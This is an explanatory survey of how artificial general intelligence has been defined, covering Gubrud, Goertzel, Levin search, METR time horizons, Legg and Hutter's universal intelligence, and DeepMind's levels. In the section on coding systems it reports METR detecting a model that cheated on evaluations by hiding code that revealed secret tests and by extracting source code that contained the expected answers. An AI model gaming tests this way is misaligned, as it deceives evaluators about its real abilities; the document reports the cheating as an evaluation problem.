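# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: programmed systems, brain emulations and networks

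## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of problems, including ones new to it. By contrast, narrow AI, such as a chess engine, can do only one task or a small family of tasks. Beyond this, researchers disagree about how capable AGI must be. Some require the abilities of an ordinary adult, and others those of an expert. Some also count only software that people design or train, which would exclude a computer copy of a person's brain, however intelligent it was.

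The choice of definition affects whether existing systems count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current generative models are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under definitions that use a scale of capability levels, a battery of psychological tests, or the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact results need an independent check. Whatever that check finds, two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about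 whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms race that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He expected that machines able to copy themselves and build products molecule by molecule would let a state multiply its arsenal in a day or so, and that two evenly matched rivals with such machines would each feel pressure to start first. He thought artificial intelligence could produce much the same situation even if molecular manufacturing never worked. People limit how fast a country can produce and fight because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, and a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

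Gubrud needed a name for a machine that could stand in for people anywhere in a war economy. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

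The term came back a few years later. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI" and that he emailed friends to ask for something less provocative. He admitted in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

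The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, has little in common with Gubrud's. It requires an AGI to understand and control itself reasonably well, to deal with many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and to learn how to handle problems that were unknown to it when it was created. Unlike Gubrud's, it doesn't compare the machine with humans or mention industrial or military uses. Goertzel and Pennachin stressed variety and learning because they wanted to distinguish AGI research from work on narrow systems.

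Performing a variety of tasks is not quite enough to make a system general, though. MIRI's *What is AGI?* describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow algorithms. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would fall short of AGI because it could not take on a more or less arbitrary problem in an unfamiliar setting and carry over what it had learned elsewhere. Its uneven abilities would not disqualify it, since any particular person's are much the same. On this view, adding a hundred more algorithms would let the system perform more tasks without making it more general.

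### Four things to settle

Gubrud's definition and the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book differ in several ways that are easier to compare separately. Anyone defining AGI has to decide which systems may qualify, given how they came about (the origin condition), and what those systems must be able to do (the capacity condition). They also have to decide whom or what to compare the systems with, and how well the systems must do in the comparison (the reference standard). Finally, they need a way to test for all this. Few definitions cover all of these points. Gubrud's is a good one to analyse because he followed it with a paragraph of explanation.

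Gubrud set almost no limits on how the systems originate. They have to be AI, and they may be modelled on the human brain but need not be. "Modelled on" is loose enough to cover both brain emulation, which reproduces one particular brain closely enough to behave as it does, and neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles of the brain without copying a particular one. Gubrud had no reason to separate them, since either could do the industrial work he had in mind. He discussed networks only as a use for machines that are already general, imagining armies of them working together on large problems.

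His capacity condition requires both the mental ability to handle general knowledge and practical usefulness on the job. His examples of jobs are running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Because it includes piloting, his definition covers physical control, while many later definitions leave out physical work.

Gubrud's definition uses two reference standards. It compares a system's complexity and speed with those of the human brain, and its usefulness on the job with that of the person who would otherwise do the work. A system could meet only one of these standards, since one much simpler than a brain might still run a mine. Gubrud's explanation gives priority to job performance: he wrote that what matters is whether the systems can replace human brains in such tasks. He did not say whose brains, but his examples include piloting and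 battle planning, which are done by trained specialists. In effect, he asked for a system that is a competent professional in every job at once, which no single human is.

He gave no test. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson later proposed an employment test, which, as MIRI describes it, requires AI programs to have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. MIRI suggested that examiners could list such jobs and set a vocational exam for each. Goertzel has offered less demanding tests, such as whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee, or whether one can enrol at a university and earn a degree.

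Small changes of wording can change what a definition covers. Burnell and colleagues drop the words "industrial or military" when they reproduce Gubrud's sentence, so their version covers operations of any kind and no longer shows what he was worried about. The table lists Gubrud's original with three other definitions, including the working definition of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

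| Definition | Which systems may qualify | What they must do | Compared with whom | Test in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | AI systems, brain-like or not | Use general knowledge; serve in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations | The human brain, and whoever would otherwise do the job | None |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | AI systems | Solve varied complex problems and learn new ones, with some self-understanding and self-control | Nobody | None |
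| METR | AI | Automate the vast majority of non-physical work, including projects that last months | Experts | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | AI systems, whatever their mechanism | Match human cognition across ten faculties | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | The same unpublished tasks for people and machines, under the same conditions |

The word "general" in the capacity column is also ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality that researchers use. One distinction in their list matters a good deal for AGI, between a system that can perform many predefined tasks and one that people could train for any task. A learner of the right kind would be general in the second sense before it had learned to do anything. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly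 sorts definitions into those that count tasks, those that emphasise transfer from one task to another, those that list the abilities a system must show, and those that look for a single mechanism from which all the abilities would follow. It criticises each kind, for instance faulting definitions that count tasks for ignoring the resources a system uses to perform them.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything. People's abilities vary too much with schooling, culture and access to tools to set a single level, and human competence is itself adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks, so even a fixed human baseline would not measure generality. Burnell and colleagues have a workable answer to the objection about variation. They propose choosing a population, giving it the same instructions and tools as the machine, and reporting the percentage of people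 the machine beats. This also makes explicit which humans, which tasks and what conditions the comparison involves. Aguilera Briones identifies these as three hidden parameters, which a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves unstated. The objection about narrowness is harder to answer, but it is strongest if generality has to be total. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general but holds that some are more general than others, and he has formally defined generality separately from the degree of intelligence.

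Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which people it is compared with. A system could beat the median school-leaver in all ten faculties and still be unable to carry out an expert's project over several months. It would score well on the profile that Burnell and colleagues propose but would not be AGI on METR's definition.

### Three meanings of "programming"

The four definitions in the table restrict a system's origin only by requiring that it be artificial. Authors who restrict origin further usually use the word "program", which has three easily confused meanings.

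"Programmed" can describe a system's origin, meaning that developers wrote or trained it. The word fits neural networks only loosely, because developers write a training procedure and choose the data, and the procedure then adjusts the many numbers that determine how the network behaves. But developers still make the network deliberately, and "programmed system" normally covers trained systems as well as hand-written ones.

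It can also mean only that the system runs on a programmable computer. Nearly everything that anyone calls AI does, so a definition that requires this excludes very little.

"Programmed" can also mean that the system writes programs itself, a capacity that AI systems now have to a considerable degree. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI run that moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

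A chess engine has developers and runs on a computer, but it cannot write code. A language model that writes code is programmed in all of these senses. A human software engineer writes programs but was not made by developers and does not run on a computer. A brain emulation would run on a programmable computer, using a simulator written by engineers, but the organisation that makes it intelligent would come from a brain that no developer designed, so it would not be programmed in the sense of origin. Whether it could write programs would depend on whose brain was emulated. An emulated software engineer could write code and still fail a definition that admits only systems that developers wrote or trained.

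### Three routes to a general system

Designed software is the route AI companies are taking today. Developers set out to write or train a capable system, and they can usually say what they were trying to achieve even when they cannot explain how the finished system works. The Kludge AI also counts as designed software, because a team deliberately chose its narrow parts and joined them together.

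In brain emulation, researchers would record the structure of a particular biological brain in enough detail to build a computer model that behaves as the brain does. If this worked, the model would inherit its general intelligence from the person whose brain was recorded, along with that person's knowledge, habits and blind spots.

Network emergence would not need any single system to be general. Many connected people, programs or AI agents might together do what none of them can do alone, without anyone having planned it. This differs from one of the four pathways that Genewein and colleagues examine, in which large collectives of AI agents give rise to superintelligence. They start from AGI and ask what lies beyond it, whereas network emergence as a route to AGI would start from parts that fall short of it.

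### Superintelligence, strong AI and consciousness

Writers often conflate AGI with superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, uses both terms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Most of the literature defines AGI as roughly level with people and superintelligence as far above them, though definitions differ on how far. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, 2025). Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of humans.

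This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. Gubrud already thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of education. He also expected AI to help improve itself once it reached human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning. These are predictions about what would follow from AGI, so a definition can leave them open. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly reserves "AGI" for human-level AI and gives separate names to AI that makes human labour obsolete and to AI that can carry on AI research without human scientists, since either could arrive before or after AGI.

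"Strong AI" is worse because it has two established meanings. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. In philosophy, it is John Searle's name for a claim he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would actually have a mind, not merely behave as if it had one. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the term partly because of this ambiguity and partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting name for the chess computer Deep Blue.

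A definition of AGI can be complete without answering Searle's question about minds. Gubrud wrote that his systems did not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that their work did not strictly require. Some definitions include terms that sound close to consciousness, such as "self-understanding" in Goertzel and Pennachin's book or "metacognition" on the list of ten faculties. But Burnell and colleagues use "metacognition" to mean a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. An examiner could check for that by comparing how confident a system says it is in its answers with how often it is right, whether or not the system feels anything.

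## AGI as the ability to devise procedures and write programs

Some people define general intelligence as the ability to find a procedure for a problem when nobody has supplied one, rather than by a list of tasks. A procedure is any series of steps that a person or machine can follow without further insight, such as long division, a recipe or a computer program. Computers already carry out any procedure that someone writes as a program, so a machine that could also write the right program for each new problem might seem to need nothing else. The theory of computation makes this idea precise, so it is easier to see what the idea leaves out.

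### Running a procedure and finding one

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that reads a description of any other computing machine, along with its input, and does what that machine would do. This universal Turing machine can run every procedure that any computer can run. An ordinary laptop is the same kind of machine, apart from its limited memory. It can run a chess engine or a weather model, but somebody has to write the program first. A definition of general intelligence that required only universality in Turing's sense would therefore include every laptop.

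Finding the program is a separate task, and a completely general method for it exists. Leonid Levin's 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* considers problems whose answers are quick to check even if they are hard to find. One of his examples is filling a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given the numbers along the border and rules about which numbers may be neighbours. Levin proved that every problem of this type has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and a small amount of added running time.

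The algorithm, now known as Levin search, does no reasoning about the problem. It tries programs. It can't simply run them to completion one after another, because some never stop and no general method can tell which, so it rations their time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for an ordinary computer:

1. Start with a tiny budget of computing steps.
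2. Go through the programs from the shortest upwards, and run each program of n bits for a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the budget. Every extra bit halves a program's ration.
3. Check what each program produces, and stop if the answer is correct.
4. If no program succeeds, double the budget and go back to step 2.

The rations in a round never add up to more than the budget, as long as no program is also the beginning of a longer one. Repeating the rounds adds little time, since all the earlier ones together take fewer steps than the last. The search is slow mainly because of the rationing. If the best program has n bits and needs t steps, including the check, it gets enough time only when the budget reaches about 2ⁿ × t. The whole search takes a small multiple of that.

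Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in 1,000 steps. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the search takes roughly a billion steps, and a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes in a few seconds. If the program is 60 bits long and still takes 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10²¹ steps, and the same computer needs more than 30,000 years. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, and hardly any useful program is that short.

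In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Jürgen Schmidhuber remarks that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ don't even make sense within this universe. He also describes a later method by Marcus Hutter that cuts the factor to below five. Hutter's method searches for proofs about programs, and this search adds another constant, which may also be huge.

If AGI were defined only as the ability to solve any solvable problem eventually, Levin search would qualify, at least for problems with checkable answers. Its program fits on half a page but has had little practical use. Devising procedures must therefore mean finding them in a reasonable time, which requires good search as well as universality.

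### Making the search shorter

The time Levin search takes depends on the length of the right program, which depends on what the searcher already has. Ray Solomonoff, who helped to found this branch of theory, argued in 1985 that a machine with human-like problem-solving ability could not start from scratch each time. In Chedid's account of the proposal, the machine would store its earlier solutions, and new programs would call them by short references. If this reduced a program from 60 bits to 20, the search would be about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times faster.

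Schmidhuber tested a solver that reuses solutions in this way. It first had to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, for every number up to 30. It then had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The 30-disk puzzle takes more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate them all. The first set of tasks took about 0.3 days on a personal computer and the second a few days more. Reusing earlier code made the search about 1,000 times faster. However, Schmidhuber supplied some of the insight himself by choosing the first tasks to teach the solver about programs that call themselves.

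In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend the theory to language models that reason step by step. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution, so each bit of the solution that the data supply halves the search. Training therefore makes problems solvable sooner, but it doesn't make more of them solvable in principle, because a searcher with unlimited time could solve them all anyway.

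Achille and Soatto also warn that a model with enough computing power and a signal that tells it when it has succeeded can find answers by brute force, without learning anything it could use elsewhere. They call such models savants and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation. Savants are a problem for any definition of AGI that counts solved tasks, because they could get the same score as a good reasoner. Achille and Soatto admit that their proofs rely on the narrow assumption that a checker or reward function is available.

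### Learning what instinct does not supply

A comparison between species gives a less mathematical account of the same ability. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, but they can study both structures and design a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people learn many subjects that evolution did not prepare them for, including calculus and spaceflight. On this account, general intelligence is whatever makes such learning possible, and an AGI would be able to learn in the same way.

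This account requires breadth of ability but places few requirements on its level. A machine could be weaker than a person overall and still learn across many fields, so a general machine need not be human-level. It also need not be able to solve every problem. Suppose someone runs a long random string through a secure hash function, which turns it into a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The person who chose the string can write a trivial program that prints it, but nobody else can find it, however intelligent they are, because a random string has no short program for a search to find. A machine's failure to recover the string is therefore not evidence that it lacks generality.

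A system that learns across fields can also make plans that combine them. DeepMind's AlphaGo can only search for winning moves on a Go board. A general system with the same goal might learn that its opponent is human, that tired people play worse, and that a phone call in the middle of the night would wake him. Planning the call would require knowledge of people and telephones as well as Go.

People are better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, metalwork and swordfighting, so these skills presumably have something in common. Solomonoff's proposal also depends on overlap between problems, since an old solution shortens a new program only when the two problems share parts. How much different problems share is an empirical question. Some people predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, but a specialised program was enough. The same might be true of programming, or programming might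 draw on most of the abilities people use to solve other problems.

### Good's argument from machine design

The idea that machines might learn to design machines is older than Levin search. I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and much more economical one. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), starts with a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity (quoted in section 1). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

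He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, with the less famous proviso that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, reproduces the full passage.

A machine that surpasses people at everything would, by definition, surpass them at designing machines. The further claim that this would lead to an intelligence explosion is a prediction, and it could be wrong. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or a brilliant design might have to wait years for experiments and factories.

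I. J. Good argued that a machine capable of everything would also be capable of designing machines. His argument does not support the converse, that a system is general because it can write software, even software for AI.

AI can also speed up the design of AI long before it surpasses people at everything. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is much larger than the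 measured change in the pace of progress. The employees may be overestimating, or the models may help with only part of what progress requires.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "automated coder" for an AI that could do all the coding at a company building AGI, replacing its coding staff. People might still choose which experiments to run. An automated coder would program at a professional standard but would not necessarily be an AGI.

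### What coding systems can do now

The best-known measure of programming ability is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

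In the usual form of the curve, the odds of success are (h/t)ᵇ, where t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly the odds fall as t increases. When t equals h, the odds are even. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can handle, and the agent usually works several times faster than the human.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it had an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take people that long. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

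Newer models have reached the limits of the tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
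|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It had detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Levin search has a similar weakness. It stops at the first program that passes the check, so if the check is a flawed set of tests, it can accept a program that fools them. METR still doubted that the model could fully automate AI research, partly because its scores on other benchmarks were close to its rivals'.

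The estimated horizon also depends on how METR does the analysis. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In November, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

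Even when AI time horizons double at a steady rate, some doublings may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rapid growth looks real, but claims about a model's exact horizon in hours deserve less trust.

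Even an accurate time horizon would describe only the kind of work METR tests, which is self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a computer can score. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would work faster. It has found similar growth but different horizons in other fields, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

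Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large and growing. He uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail. His argument is compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because assistants that can't finish long projects alone may still save their users a lot of time.

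METR has since tried to measure some of what its earlier tasks left out. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an update with harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful.

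### Does programming ability make a system general?

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. She pointed out that Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top software engineers. This standard is high but covers only coding, so meeting it would not satisfy METR's much broader definition, or OpenAI's, which Fletcher and Khan quote as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fletcher and Khan treat parity in coding as evidence of specialised competence, and they note that software has beaten people at single tasks for decades.

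Their objection is not decisive, because programming differs from other jobs in that programs can do those jobs. A system that plays chess badly can write a chess engine, and one that makes mistakes in arithmetic can write a calculator. An excellent translator can't use translation to make up for being bad at chess. So when a system that programs well fails at a task, one still has to ask whether it could have built a tool that succeeds.

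But building a tool usually requires some way to tell whether it works. Programming has unusually many ways to check. A compiler finds some mistakes in seconds, and tests find others. A team that moves a large codebase to a new language, as in the example in section 1, can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Developers can also train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers automatically. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as it is when judging whether a research direction is promising.

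METR's evaluation-design task is especially relevant here because an evaluation is a tool for checking, and a system that could build any tool it lacked should be able to build a good one. None of the models' designs impressed METR's staff. The staff are specialists, and the models might have done better against a lower standard, but the result is evidence against the claim that a good coder can already build any tool it lacks.

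Code also can't produce knowledge of a particular situation by itself. An experienced employee may know why a strange line in a program must stay, or which customer will object if a report changes. If nobody has written this down, no search through possible programs will reveal it. An AI agent could ask, or write software to collect the information, but it would then have to wait for people to answer, and their answers might be inaccurate.

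Physical skills raise a similar problem. A program that controls a robot arm still needs the arm itself, and learning to use it well takes physical practice or a realistic simulator. This matters more for definitions that cover physical work, such as Gubrud's, than for those that don't, such as METR's.

A defender of the programming view can reply that a sufficiently good programmer would write the simulator, train the controller and work out whom to ask. This reply is fair when the system lacks a procedure. It is weaker when the system lacks a robot or a fact that only one person knows, though human experts lack those too until someone provides them. Under this reply, the system could come to perform almost any task, given time and access, but may not be able to do so now. That is closer to the second sense of "general" from section 1 than to the first.

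It also matters who notices that a tool is missing. If engineers see that a model is bad at chess and connect it to a chess engine, they have added a part to something like the Kludge AI. If the model recognises the weakness, then writes and tests an engine without being told to, it has devised a procedure for a problem that nobody had solved for it. Most coding benchmarks can't distinguish these cases well, because the people who write them have already defined the problem and how to recognise a solution.

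A system could also be generally intelligent without being able to code, since people devised procedures for farming, navigation and law thousands of years before anyone wrote a computer program. For a machine that runs on a computer, programming would be an obvious skill to learn early. But a model that programs well after extensive training on code may have a narrow skill, like a beaver's ability to build dams, rather than a general ability to learn, and watching it write more code won't show which it has. A better test would be to give it tasks in a field that its training barely covered and measure how quickly it learns.

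## AGI as doing or learning a wide range of tasks

Anyone who wants to measure how well a system learns in general has to decide which tasks count and how to combine the results. Several well-known definitions of intelligence and AGI make these choices explicitly. Some score a system on what it achieves across many tasks, and others on how little experience it needs to learn each one. The most abstract definition covers every task that a computer program could define.

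### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this definition into a formula.

They describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job can take this form, as long as someone can express success as a number.

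The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each action.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in response to the agent's actions.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose rules a computer program could express and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
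- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one particular universal computer, the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, just as every extra bit halves a program's ration in Levin search.
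- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. In an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

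Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward only if it switches buttons every turn. The third is chess. One agent is a chess program like Deep Blue, and the other is a simple learner that records how often each button has given a reward but ignores which one it pressed last. The numbers below are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs.

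| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons pays | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Plain average** | | | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | 0.016 | 0.061 |

The chess program has the higher unweighted average, but the learner's weighted sum is almost four times as high. Perfect chess adds only about 0.0002 to the chess program's weighted sum. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic learner above Deep Blue, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

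### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment. This is impossible in general, because no method can determine which of the shorter programs will eventually stop (section 2). The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accept these limits and compare their formula with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets it.

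They also describe AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, for the same reasons.

A practical test would need a sample of environments and a computable substitute for K. One candidate is Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already uses it to grade letter series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and harder ones reach 14. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results. However, it only requires them to predict a series, whereas Legg and Hutter want agents that act and deal with the consequences.

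A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the reference machine that runs it, much as a recipe's length depends on whether the cook already knows how to make pastry. Suppose the reference machine in the example had the rules of chess built in, so that chess took 2 bits while the button games took 6 and 8. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner 0.015, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

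Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect rankings, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice can make AIXI perform badly. They chose reference machines that make one particular environment very likely. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With such a machine, AIXI follows the policy, however foolish, unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so, and it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. By changing the reference machine, Leike and Hutter could bring AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum, and that of any computable policy as close as they liked to the maximum.

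Their machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one for a real test, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines from the definition. Until someone does, universal intelligence is a family of measures, one for each reference machine.

The weights are open to objection even on a sensible machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore score very well by excelling at simple games, even if it were hopeless at anything resembling a hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) keeps the idea of achieving many goals in many environments but argues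 against reducing it to a single scale, because AI can be superhuman at one thing and make surprising mistakes at another, sometimes within the same field.

The formula also ranks agents from random behaviour up to AIXI without setting a threshold for AGI. Human level would be an obvious choice, but Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

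### Definitions by human work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets a threshold based on human performance, and it draws its tasks from the labour market instead of the set of computable environments. It is much closer to what employers and governments care about, and it doesn't require a reference machine.

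The definition in OpenAI's charter needs a way to count work. Suppose AI could do every desk job in a country and no manual ones, and that desk workers were 45% of the workforce but earned 60% of the wages. The AI could do most of the work measured by wages, but not by number of workers. The mix of work also changes over time. When machines do a job cheaply, its price tends to fall, so it makes up less of the economy's value, while people find new jobs that nobody has tested AI on. The charter doesn't specify a date or a method of counting, although the definition has mattered to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft (section 9).

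In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold with levels. *Levels of AGI* rates a system's performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
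| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill. To be rated Competent, for example, a translation system would have to beat half of those who know both languages, which is much harder than beating half the population. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks and may be far better at some. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI and found no general system at the Competent level. They rated narrow systems on the same scale, so a chess engine could be Superhuman without being general.

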